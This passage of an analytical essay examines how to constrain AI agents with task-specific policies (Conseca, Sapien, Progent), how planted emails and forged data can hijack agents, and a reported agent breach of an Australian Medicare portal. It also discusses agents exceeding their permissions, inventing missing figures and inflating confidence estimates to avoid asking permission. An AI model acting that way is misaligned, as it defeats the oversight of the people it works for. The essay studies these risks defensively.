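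Conseca and Sapien therefore produce a new policy for every request. Tsai and Bagdasarian, who describe Conseca in *Contextual Agent Security*, say that a personal security expert would ideally write each policy. Since no user has such an expert on call, Conseca uses a language model instead.

### How Conseca works

Conseca starts from *trusted context*, which is information that an attacker probably can't alter. The operator decides what to include. In the prototype, Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted the user's name, the date and time, the tools' documentation, a list of email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. They did not trust the contents of emails. Trusting more information helps the model write a tighter policy but gives an attacker more places to interfere. Even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so an operator might trust addresses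 from its own monitored domain but not others.

A language model receives the user's request, the trusted context, the tools' documentation and example policies. It then writes a policy that states, for each tool call, whether the call may run, what conditions its arguments must meet, and a reason in plain English. The operator can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, or keep it for a later audit.

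From then on, an ordinary program checks each command the agent proposes against the conditions and allows or refuses it. The same command always gets the same result, and an email can't change a refusal because the program doesn't interpret emails. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else. If its commands keep failing, the prototype ends the task after ten failures.

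In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model wrote these two entries, among others:

| Tool call | May it run? | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | The sender field contains "alice", the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires urgent responses from Alice to people on the work email list |
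| Delete an email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

The second entry is hard to fault. The first shows how much a request can change when it becomes a rule. The policy replaces the vague word "urgent" with a case-sensitive search for "urgent" in the subject line. A reply headed "Server down" would fail, and so would one headed "Urgent". A message about lunch would pass if its subject included the word in lower case, because the policy places no condition on the body. The reason also describes a narrower rule than the condition, which accepts any address at the company's domain and not just those on Alice's list. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, perhaps automated ones, to check that reasons and conditions match.

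In the 20-task test described earlier, which Tsai and Bagdasarian ran five times, the agent finished an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 under Conseca. The six tasks that the unrestricted agent usually failed were too long or too complex for it. Some of the additional failures under Conseca occurred because it blocked steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing in it, and the basic agent couldn't work around the refusals.

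There is less evidence for the security result, which comes from the planted request to forward emails about security vulnerabilities. That example shows that a policy written for the task can distinguish between two uses of the same action, but not how often it will. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that a full evaluation needs data from real agents and users, because tasks that researchers invent don't capture the variety of situations agents will meet.

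They describe two fundamental limitations. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, of social norms and of what the task requires. The model also sees only trusted context, so it can't predict actions that depend on anything else. For example, if Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model has to write a policy for tasks it hasn't read.

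Conseca also checks each action without regard to earlier ones, so a rule that allows one harmless email will also allow a thousand sent one by one, even if together they do harm. The sales agent could exploit the same weakness by opening Dana's records one at a time.

### Rules that depend on what has already happened

Sapien's policies are *stateful*, meaning that what the agent may do next depends on what it has done and seen so far. A policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and a call runs only if adding it to the history gives the beginning of a permitted sequence.

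For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and the amount must match what it read. A Conseca policy could restrict payment to Acme but couldn't specify the amount, because nobody knows it until the agent has read the list. Sapien's policy states in advance that the payment must equal the invoice amount, and the number is filled in later.

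This is what Tiffany and colleagues mean when they say that data from the run may enter the checks without changing the criteria. A planted email that says "Pay Eve instead" does not change what the policy permits, because the rule about Acme was in place before the agent read anything. But someone who inserts a forged Acme invoice can still change the number that the rule uses. The payment would then be wrong even though it met the original criterion, just as the car with the faulty GPS met its standard for having arrived.

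Sapien also addresses the case of the manager's email. Suppose a user writes, "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The initial policy allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves the rest unspecified. The policy-writing model then reads the page and completes the policy. If the list says to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of some notes, the new part permits one forwarded message and one email, with both recipients fixed. The agent may do these in either order, but it must read each document before sending anything about it.

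Here, data from the run does shape the rules. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user delegated to the page, as though he had typed its contents into his request. They accept that an attacker who can edit the page will get a bad policy written, but add that he wouldn't need to trick any model, because he could just add a task to the list. The defence works if the user knows who can edit the page. He has handed those people part of the setter's job. If the agent could edit the page too, it could rig the process by writing its own permissions. In the example it can't, because the first policy only lets it fetch the page.

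Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, Sapien can ask a language model a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker might fool that model, but a wrong "yes" satisfies only one condition, and the agent still has to meet the rest.

### What "ruled out" means in Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They compared it with an agent that had no policy and with a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

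| Measure | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, out of 97 | Baseline | 0 to 2 fewer | 1 to 5 fewer |
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out, out of 949 | 0% | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model: attacks ruled out, out of 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models: attacks ruled out, out of 40 per model | 0% | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

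On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien came within 4% of the success rate without a policy. On the 20-task subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. When Sapien blocked legitimate work, the policy often relied on a wrong guess about data that its author had not seen. One policy required the hotel name given in the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

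Tiffany and colleagues based the security figures on what the policy permits, rather than on how often attacks succeeded in tests. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. If none would, the policy rules the attack out. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a language model would give the attacker's preferred answer. An agent without a policy scores 0% by definition, because nothing prevents a hijacked agent from acting. To classify the attacks, they checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, replayed known attacks, and had another model search for a permitted sequence that would work. They then judged the remaining cases by hand.

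This is a demanding test, and a fairer one of a fixed context than a success rate would be, because the result doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. It does assume that the model writes the first policy faithfully, the request really comes from the user, the tools work as documented, and the agent can't bypass the check. The figures can't be compared with those of Shi and colleagues, who counted attacks that actually fooled an agent.

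Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out (about 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on the content of something the agent legitimately reads or writes. In one Toolathlon goal, the attacker wants a rejected job candidate to appear as a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that summary, so no rule about tools or file names can distinguish the honest version from the false one. Similarly, Sapien could keep the sales agent out of Dana's file, but it might not stop the agent from making up the three missing figures.

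Another 16% of the remaining AgentDojo attacks succeeded because Sapien often leaves reading unrestricted so the agent can explore. This matters for cases like the Medicare portal, because a research agent has to visit pages that nobody listed beforehand, and a policy that lets it request any page may not distinguish reading a site from abusing it. Tiffany and colleagues have the same difficulty with tools that run arbitrary code, where enforcing a policy would require determining what a program does before allowing it. They withheld one such tool from all the agents they tested on Toolathlon.

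The checks are quick unless they call a language model, but writing the policy takes time. On the full Toolathlon set, an average task took 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 seconds to write the policy, compared with 548 seconds without a policy. This delay is tolerable for a task that takes an agent ten minutes but would be irritating for a quick calendar change.

### Whose policy is it if a model wrote it?

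The remedy requires a principal to set the limits, but in these systems a language model writes them. If the analyst types "Compile the quarterly sales report" and a model turns this into forty lines of conditions that she never sees, she has probably set only the topic.

One can reply that drafting a rule is different from deciding on it, just as a client can adopt a contract her lawyer wrote. The policy-writing model also works before the agent starts, when there is no half-finished report and there are no missing figures to find. It can't choose a context to excuse a particular shortcut, because nothing yet shows which shortcut would be useful. Tiffany and colleagues add that translating a request into rules is a narrower job than carrying it out, and leaves a model less room to drift or improvise.

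A client reads and signs a contract, but Conseca makes approval of the policy optional. Tiffany and colleagues consider it an advantage of Sapien that it protects users "without humans writing or auditing policies". In their tests, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. If that model tends to interpret "compile" too broadly, it will do so both when writing the policy and when acting, and the check will not catch the error.

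The analyst may therefore have set some parts of the policy but not others. If she asked the agent to send the report to Alice and the policy permits sending it only to Alice, the limit is hers even though a model wrote it. If she said nothing about sources and the policy opens every shared folder, the model has only predicted what she would allow. Such a policy still has an advantage over leaving the choice to the agent, because the prediction is recorded before the work starts and doesn't change when the figures turn out to be missing.

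Approval could turn the guess into a decision, if the analyst knows what she is approving. Few people can read the search patterns in Conseca's policies. In Alice's case, the plain-English reason would mislead her, because it describes a stricter rule than the program applies. Showing her the consequence would be better, for example "The agent may email anyone at your company if the subject contains 'urgent'." Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the version the user approved, so that later checks enforce that version and not a revised one.

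Even a policy that captures the analyst's wishes perfectly carries only her authority. If she writes "use whatever files you need", a faithful policy will let the agent open Dana's. Sapien won't catch this, because Tiffany and colleagues designed it to match actions to the request, not to judge the request. The company therefore needs its own policy that takes precedence over hers.

Shi and colleagues' Progent does this with *generic policies*, which apply to every task. The organisation, the agent's builders and the users can each have one, ranked by priority. If a higher policy explicitly forbids a call, no lower policy can allow it, so a company rule against opening personnel notes would hold whatever the analyst typed. An explicit permission in a higher policy is also final, because the program checks the next policy only if the higher one neither allows nor forbids the call. If the company's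 policy allowed its agents to open all sales files, a lower-priority rule protecting Dana's files would have no effect. This differs from the principle that everyone with standing must agree, under which the lowest limit applies. A company that wants that principle should use its top policy for prohibitions and leave permissions to the lower policies.

### Tightening freely, widening with approval

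Policies sometimes have to change during a task, and Progent treats the two directions of change differently. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a *narrowing* if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that it allows nothing the old one didn't. If it allows even one new call, it is an *expansion*. A language model proposes the changes, but a solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, decides which kind each one is. Narrowings take effect at once and expansions wait for approval. This is a *tighten-only rule*, under which the acting system can make its limits stricter but never looser.

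In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email says to send a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes three more tools, an expansion that needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose email access, the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

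Sapien would handle the same request without a second approval, because the user has already named the email as a source of tasks. Asking again adds an interruption, but it lets an approver who looks closely catch a list that somebody has tampered with.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the results depended on how Progent handled changes:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
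| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| All changes accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| Narrowings accepted, expansions refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy provided most of the protection, but letting it change was more secure than freezing it, even when every expansion was accepted. This is because the agent learns facts that justify a tighter limit than anyone could have written at the start. For the sales agent, this favours fixing an outer limit and letting the limits within it tighten.

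Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so an approver would not have been overwhelmed. Still, an analyst with a deadline may not review them as well as a careful reviewer in an experiment. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can permit too much if users approve the wrong expansion or give a vague task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent relies on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates a policy, so planted text might loosen the limits. The objection seems to concern an earlier design, since the paper mentions two successive prompts but no solver. The solver addresses the problem only if someone is prepared to refuse policy expansions, so the problem returns if an operator sets Progent to accept all of them.

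Another limit of a tighten-only rule is that it keeps the set of permitted actions from growing but doesn't ensure that the right ones remain. Suppose the approved policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and planted text gives a stranger's name as the user's. Allowing messages only to the stranger would narrow the policy, so Progent would apply the change without asking. The agent would gain no permission, because it could already message the stranger, but it could no longer message anyone else.

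### Limits that get lost on the way

The company may write a good policy and still enforce a different one. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system reduces the permission to "may send mail" when it creates the credential that the mail service will check. The mail service checks the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob, so the user's limit is not enforced even though every component followed its own rule.

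One proposed general test is to describe everything the credentials and checks would let the agent do, in the policy's own terms, and confirm that the policy permits all of it. The test requires an accurate account of what each tool does. After an update, a tool might start passing data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments, and the old approval would no longer cover its effects.

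Limits can also disappear when an agent delegates. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two others, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, agents need a shared record in which they reserve a purchase before making it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the tighten-only idea to delegation, so that the limits an agent passes on must be at least as strict as its own. In the paper's evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

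Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. If the head of security ends an incident, she can stop the agent from reading more records, but she can't recall what it has already sent. Revoking its credential also doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted.

### Penalties after the event

Sanctions apply to people and companies, so they can reach a developer that released a careless model or an operator that switched off its checks. They have no direct effect on the agent, and they depend on somebody finding out. In the Medicare case, the breach was slow to come to light. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the June breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified the Australian agency on 10 September, using an email address for tip-offs from the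 public. The agency's staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. By then nearly three months had passed since the breach, and the government's own systems had not detected it.

It is unclear whether anyone could have been punished. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in Cyprus Mail, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. The federal police had not tested whether those laws applied, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Intrusion offences usually require that a person meant to get in, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional.

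In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, though Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings behind them. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and looking at a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could avoid the problem of intent because it would depend on whether the company took adequate steps beforehand, which would give developers and operators a reason to install the kinds of checks described above. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that the government plans a regulator with powers to oversee security controls, test models independently and impose significant penalties. The government intends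 to introduce the legislation in 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Such a duty would have shortened the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would have done little to shorten the weeks before that record, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach. Software that checks every call can also log every call it refuses, and OpenAI might have learned in June, from an alert after the first few refusals, that its agent was trying to get into a government website.

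## Situations the setter did not foresee

Software that checks every call can only enforce the policy it has, and the people who wrote that policy will not have thought of everything. Suppose that in 2019 the company defined an incident as a person without permission reading, changing or deleting company data. On Tuesday the sales agent discovers that the accounts department's AI agent moved the missing figures into Dana's file overnight. That agent has permission to edit the sales folder, and it was following instructions in an email from a stranger.

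No person touched the data, and the accounts agent had permission to edit the folder. But a stranger decided what happened to the company's figures, which is the kind of thing the people who wrote the definition were worried about. The head of security can't tell from the definition whether this was an incident.

### Where a definition runs out

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility *open texture* in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives a more exact definition, in which a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's first example is a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a strange cat or a new species, and the way people have used "cat" so far doesn't determine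 which.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can reduce by agreeing on a more exact rule, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. The company did something similar when it replaced "not too intrusive" with a score of 0.3. A more exact rule cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, since chemists might one day find a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

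Many philosophers would reply that "gold" refers to whatever has a certain atomic structure, so science can settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts leave that question open, but the answer makes little difference to the company, because people invented the category "incident" for their own purposes and scientific research will not settle what counts as one.

Open texture often shows up when something speakers took for granted stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg had also carried the child. Now that these can be different women, it is fruitless to ask which one is the "real" mother. The company wrote its definition on the assumption that only people edit files, and that anyone with permission to edit them works for the company.

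The language is usually easy to repair afterwards. The company can decide that the accounts agent's edit was an incident, or coin a new term such as "agent hijacking". But somebody has to decide, and the sales agent needs to know what to do in the meantime.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued about a similar problem since the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asks whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thinks a general word must have a *core* of settled cases, or people couldn't communicate with it. Around the core is a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share only some features with the settled ones. Logic cannot decide these cases, because deduction only begins once somebody has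 decided whether roller skates are vehicles. Hart concludes that someone must take responsibility for that decision and its consequences.

Whoever wrote the park rule could have foreseen the trouble with roller skates. Open texture is more troublesome because doubt can arise even in a rule's core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) illustrates this with J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Schauer also points out that some rules have almost no core. Montana once required only that drivers keep to a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, until a court struck the rule down. An instruction to an agent to "avoid being intrusive" would also have almost no core.

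*Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) argues that a rule's purpose matters even in its core cases. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and some patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. A truck is a standard example of a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller argues that ordinary cars seem to be easy cases only because every likely purpose of the rule gives the same answer. Whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety, it should exclude a noisy car.

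Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a late train falls asleep sitting upright at three in the morning. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge would betray the law by fining the man with the blanket and letting the passenger go.

Schauer thinks Fuller was right that rules can give bad results but wrong about what words mean. The truck is a good example only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule is for. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. The sleeping passenger is a better example, because he really was asleep, while a truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle. In such cases the language is clear and the result is still wrong. Schauer mentions an old puzzle about a surgeon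 who performs an emergency operation in a town that forbids drawing blood in the streets. He also discusses *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which New York's law on wills, read literally, gave an inheritance to a young man who had murdered his grandfather to get it.

A judge who corrects such results has to decide what the rule should have been. Hart later accepted that a legal system could, but need not, use a rule's purpose to settle which cases belong in its core. Schauer defends the opposite policy for some rules, arguing that a legal system may have to accept some bad results because the alternative is to let judges, officials and police officers rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better.

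That argument applies more strongly to the sales agent. If it could open Dana's file whenever it judged that whoever wrote the rule would have wanted an exception, it would have its old freedom back. But the company can let the agent use the rule's purpose only to restrict itself further. The agent could hold back from an act that the rule's words permit but that goes against its purpose, and ask before doing anything the words forbid. Under this version of a tighten-only rule, the man with the blanket would leave the station, and the tired passenger would have to find a guard and ask whether he could doze.

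### Why more rules do not close the gaps

The company could add a clause to its definition of an incident to cover an AI agent acting on instructions from outside the company. The next case might involve a contractor who has a staff pass but works for another firm. Or the accounts agent might misread two harmless emails and carry out an instruction that nobody gave. The new clause depends on the words "instructions" and "outside", which also have open texture.

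Longer lists also create more chances for rules to conflict. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and forty rules make 780. Whoever wrote the rules is unlikely to have considered every pair, let alone every situation in which two rules might conflict.

A company can guarantee that its policy always gives an answer by forbidding everything it doesn't list. This is a sensible default for dangerous acts, but it replaces a missing answer with one that may be wrong, as with the surgeon. Someone still has to decide whether a new act falls under an item on the list. Deferring part of the policy, as Sapien does, helps with gaps the user knew about when making the request, such as the contents of a to-do list, but not with gaps nobody suspected.

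### What the purpose can settle

Sometimes a policy's purpose plainly covers a case that its list leaves out. Suppose the policy lets the sales agent read a file called "Q3 sales", and a colleague has renamed it "Q3 sales final". The contents, the owner and the readers are the same, and nobody had a reason to care about the name, so stopping work would protect no one. It is just as plain that the agent should not delete the old reports to make room for the new one, even if the policy doesn't mention deleting them.

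Knowing the setter's purpose helps less when the setter has two purposes that conflict. If the park rule is meant to preserve both quiet and safety, a silent electric car keeps the park quiet but threatens safety. The sales agent has the same problem on Tuesday. The company wants a complete report by five o'clock and wants private notes to stay private, but the missing figures are now in Dana's file. Studying either purpose more closely won't show which comes first. Somebody with standing has to rank them or find a way to satisfy both, such as asking Dana's colleague to copy out the figures.

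A purpose can also become impossible or pointless. If the accounts agent had destroyed the only copy of the figures, it could not complete the report by any means, permitted or forbidden. An agent that keeps trying may invent numbers. If the company sold its sales division at noon, the agent could finish the report, but nobody would need it. The agent was given permission to read sales files for the report, so that permission should lapse too. Otherwise the agent would still have access to other people's data that it no longer needed, and might look for another reason to use it.

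### Why contracts have gaps

Economists have studied unforeseen situations mainly through contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why real contracts fall short of this:

- The parties can't think of every situation, or decide that thinking about unlikely ones isn't worth the effort.
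- They can't describe some situations clearly, or couldn't prove to a court that one had occurred.
- They expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a court fill the gap.
- One party keeps quiet about a possible problem because mentioning it would reveal something or weaken its position.

Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't mean to promise delivery even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas.

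When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody must still decide what to do. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the *residual rights of control*, which cover everything it leaves out. They treat owning an asset as holding its residual rights. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the publisher wants a second print run, which the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

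Ownership matters in their model because it affects what people do beforehand. Suppose the publisher could spend 30 on advertising, which would make a second run worth 40 after printing costs. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse to print until they agree on a price. If they split the 40 evenly, the publisher gets 20 and loses 10 overall, so a publisher who expects this won't advertise. If the publisher owns the press and keeps the whole 40, he gains 10 by advertising, but the printer has less reason to spend time improving the press. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go wherever it does the least damage to these efforts, which the contract doesn't cover.

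In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart says that he developed the model further with John Moore, and that it is sometimes better to split residual control between several owners. According to VoxEU, an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to leave the theory out of nearly all his later work. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them don't need to describe the physical details in advance, because they can agree on a procedure that draws out the details later. This objection is weaker here, because a company that failed to imagine a stranger taking control of its accounts agent by email probably didn't foresee what that would cost either.

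It would be a mistake for the company to give the sales agent residual control because it does most of the unwritten work, though a mechanical application of the theory might suggest this. Ownership motivates the printer because he keeps the profit, but the agent has no comparable share in the report. The model also includes only the gains of the contracting parties, and Dana isn't one of them. The theory's point that someone always controls the unlisted cases does carry over. If the company doesn't say who decides them, the agent will in practice, because it has the tools.

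### Knocking over the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward functions that designers give AI systems to incomplete contracts. They argue that designers will routinely leave things out, for much the same reasons that people who draft contracts do. Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases.

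A person whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for breaking it, that others might stop hiring her, and that she would feel bad. Courts and customs also add *implied terms* to her contract, which she can roughly work out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems likewise learn to predict what a community would condemn, and count that against an action.

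They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because that would bring back the original problem. The boxes might contain equipment for treating injured people, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the people who need the treatment. An agent has to work out which situation it is in.

In 2018 this was mostly a proposal for research. Language models can now discuss cases like the vase fluently, so recognising an implied term is easier than it was, but the overreach that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that acting on one is still difficult. Implied terms are also clearer about what is forbidden than about what is permitted. Almost everyone would agree that the sales agent shouldn't delete old reports, but there is no clear custom on whether it may open Dana's file to rescue figures that a hijacked agent put there.

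Some of the paper's economic ideas would make context shopping easier. One standard solution to a badly aligned contract is to sell the firm to the person who runs it, so that he bears all the consequences of his choices. The equivalent for an AI system is to reward it for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for instance, that a designer might reward a photo-tagging system partly for its effect on the social network's size, revenue and publicity, which could discourage offensive tags. But an agent whose purpose is the good of the whole company can connect almost any file to that purpose.

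Their discussion of authority is more useful to the company. They draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who separate the right to make a decision from the ability to make it in practice. The head of security has the right to declare an incident, but if only the sales agent can understand the logs, she may have to accept whatever it tells her. The agent then has most of the real authority, even if it can't edit the logs.

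### When a court revises a failed purpose

The law of charitable trusts has a long-standing procedure for purposes that fail. A donor gives money to trustees for a stated charitable purpose, often in a will, and that purpose may stop being useful after the donor has died. Under the doctrine of *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court or, in England, the Charity Commission can then direct the money to a similar purpose.

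Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money for books, newspapers and lectures against slavery, and a smaller sum to help people who had escaped it. The United States abolished slavery in 1865. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the first fund to support the education of freed people in the South and the second to help poor Black residents of the Boston area. Jackson's trustees did not choose these purposes on their own authority, even though they knew his aims well.

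Courts can also refuse. Beryl Buck left a fortune in oil shares for charitable work in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. The shares rose enormously in value, and the foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The money would probably have done more for people there, but in 1986 a court turned the request down because Buck's wishes could still be carried out in Marin.

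The Buck case shows why the trustee shouldn't decide whether a purpose has failed. A purpose that is merely less useful than another can look pointless to somebody who prefers the other one. The sales agent might similarly conclude that a report with blank cells is pointless and that its real task is now to recover the data. But English law does require trustees to take steps when a purpose has failed. The agent could likewise have a duty to report that its purpose seems to have failed and to leave the choice of a new one to somebody else.

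The comparison has limits. Courts use cy-près largely because the donor is dead and cannot be asked what he wants, while the company can usually ask the analyst. Courts are also slow. It took six years to settle what would happen to Jackson's money, and a company needs an answer from its head of security within hours. A court looks for the purpose closest to the donor's, which may not be the best use of the money or the fairest to the people it affects.

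### Stop, ask or proceed

An agent that meets an unforeseen case can stop, ask somebody with authority, or proceed on what the setter would probably want. To compare these options, suppose an act gains 10 if the setter would authorise it and loses 90 if not, and asking takes time and attention worth 2. Let *p* be the probability that the setter would authorise the act.

- Stopping is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 10*p* − 2, because the agent goes ahead only if the answer is yes.
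- Proceeding is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*).

| Probability of authorisation | Stop | Ask | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −80 |
| 80% | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| 95% | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 99% | 0 | 7.9 | 9 |

At 80%, an agent should still ask, even though proceeding would usually be right. Proceeding beats asking only if 90(1 − *p*) is less than 2, so *p* must exceed about 97.8%. The gain of 10 drops out of this comparison because the company gets it either way if the act is authorised. The act's value therefore can't justify skipping the question. Asking beats stopping whenever *p* is above 20%.

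These figures assume that the answer is prompt and correct. If the person answering is wrong one time in five, in either direction, asking at 80% is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 90 − 2, or 0.8, barely better than stopping. If the answer comes so late that the act has lost all its value, asking is worth −2 and the agent should stop. At 80%, delay alone never makes proceeding better than stopping.

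However, stopping can also do harm. If a stranger is still moving the company's files, every hour of inaction may do more damage. Suppose that stopping or waiting for an answer would lose the company 30, and that proceeding would prevent this loss. At 80%, proceeding is still worth −10, which is now the best of the three. Stopping halfway through a job may also leave things worse than before. Zhou and Zhang mention the case in which a message gets no acknowledgement, so the agent doesn't know whether it went out and might send it twice by trying again.

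Open texture makes *p* harder to interpret. If the definition of an incident doesn't settle the case, the agent's 80% can only be a forecast of what the head of security would decide, because there isn't already a right answer to be 80% sure of. Her decision may also depend on how the agent describes the case to her.

An agent that supplies its own figure for *p* can choose one that lets it proceed. It should ask at 97% but may proceed at 98%, and nobody can tell from a single case whether 98% was an honest estimate. If the agent reports 98% when the right figure is 80%, the company loses 16 on average each time, the difference between 6 and −10. The company could compare the agent's past estimates with the answers people later gave, but it would need well over a thousand checked cases to reliably distinguish two mistakes in a hundred from three.

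Counting how often the agent asks wouldn't solve this either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider treating an agent's willingness to seek human input as a sign that its goals match the human's, since an agent with different goals has more to lose from being overruled. They point out that such an agent could pass this test by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with the human. The sales agent, for example, could ask ten questions about file names and none about Dana.

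The company can avoid relying on *p* where mistakes would do serious harm. It can require the agent to ask before opening any personal file, however confident it is, and name a deputy to answer when the head of security is away. For emergencies, it can approve in advance a few steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending the accounts agent's access. It can leave decisions to the agent where a mistake would be minor. If the loss from opening a renamed file by mistake is 1 and the loss from asking is 2, proceeding is better than asking at any level of confidence, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating *p*.

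## When the context set in advance is false

Suppose the company asks its sales agent to tidy a customer database and says it is a practice copy. On practice data, the agent may take actions that score up to 0.9 for possible damage, but on live data the limit is 0.3. Deleting a customer's account scores 0.7. Somebody has connected the agent to the live database by mistake, so every account it deletes belongs to a real customer.

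The agent may find signs of the mistake, such as new orders still arriving. If it must accept whatever the company told it, it will keep deleting accounts. If it may replace the company's description with one it finds more convincing, it can stop. But next week, when the company correctly says that the data is live, the agent may talk itself into believing the data is only a copy and delete accounts under the limit of 0.9. The dilemma is the same if the description was true on Monday and became false on Wednesday, when someone linked the copy to the live system.

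The company has mixed a decision with a factual claim. It may decide what the agent is for and how much damage the agent may risk, just as Lewis's master can make an act permissible by saying so, but it can't make the database a copy by saying that it is one.

### What Anthropic told its models

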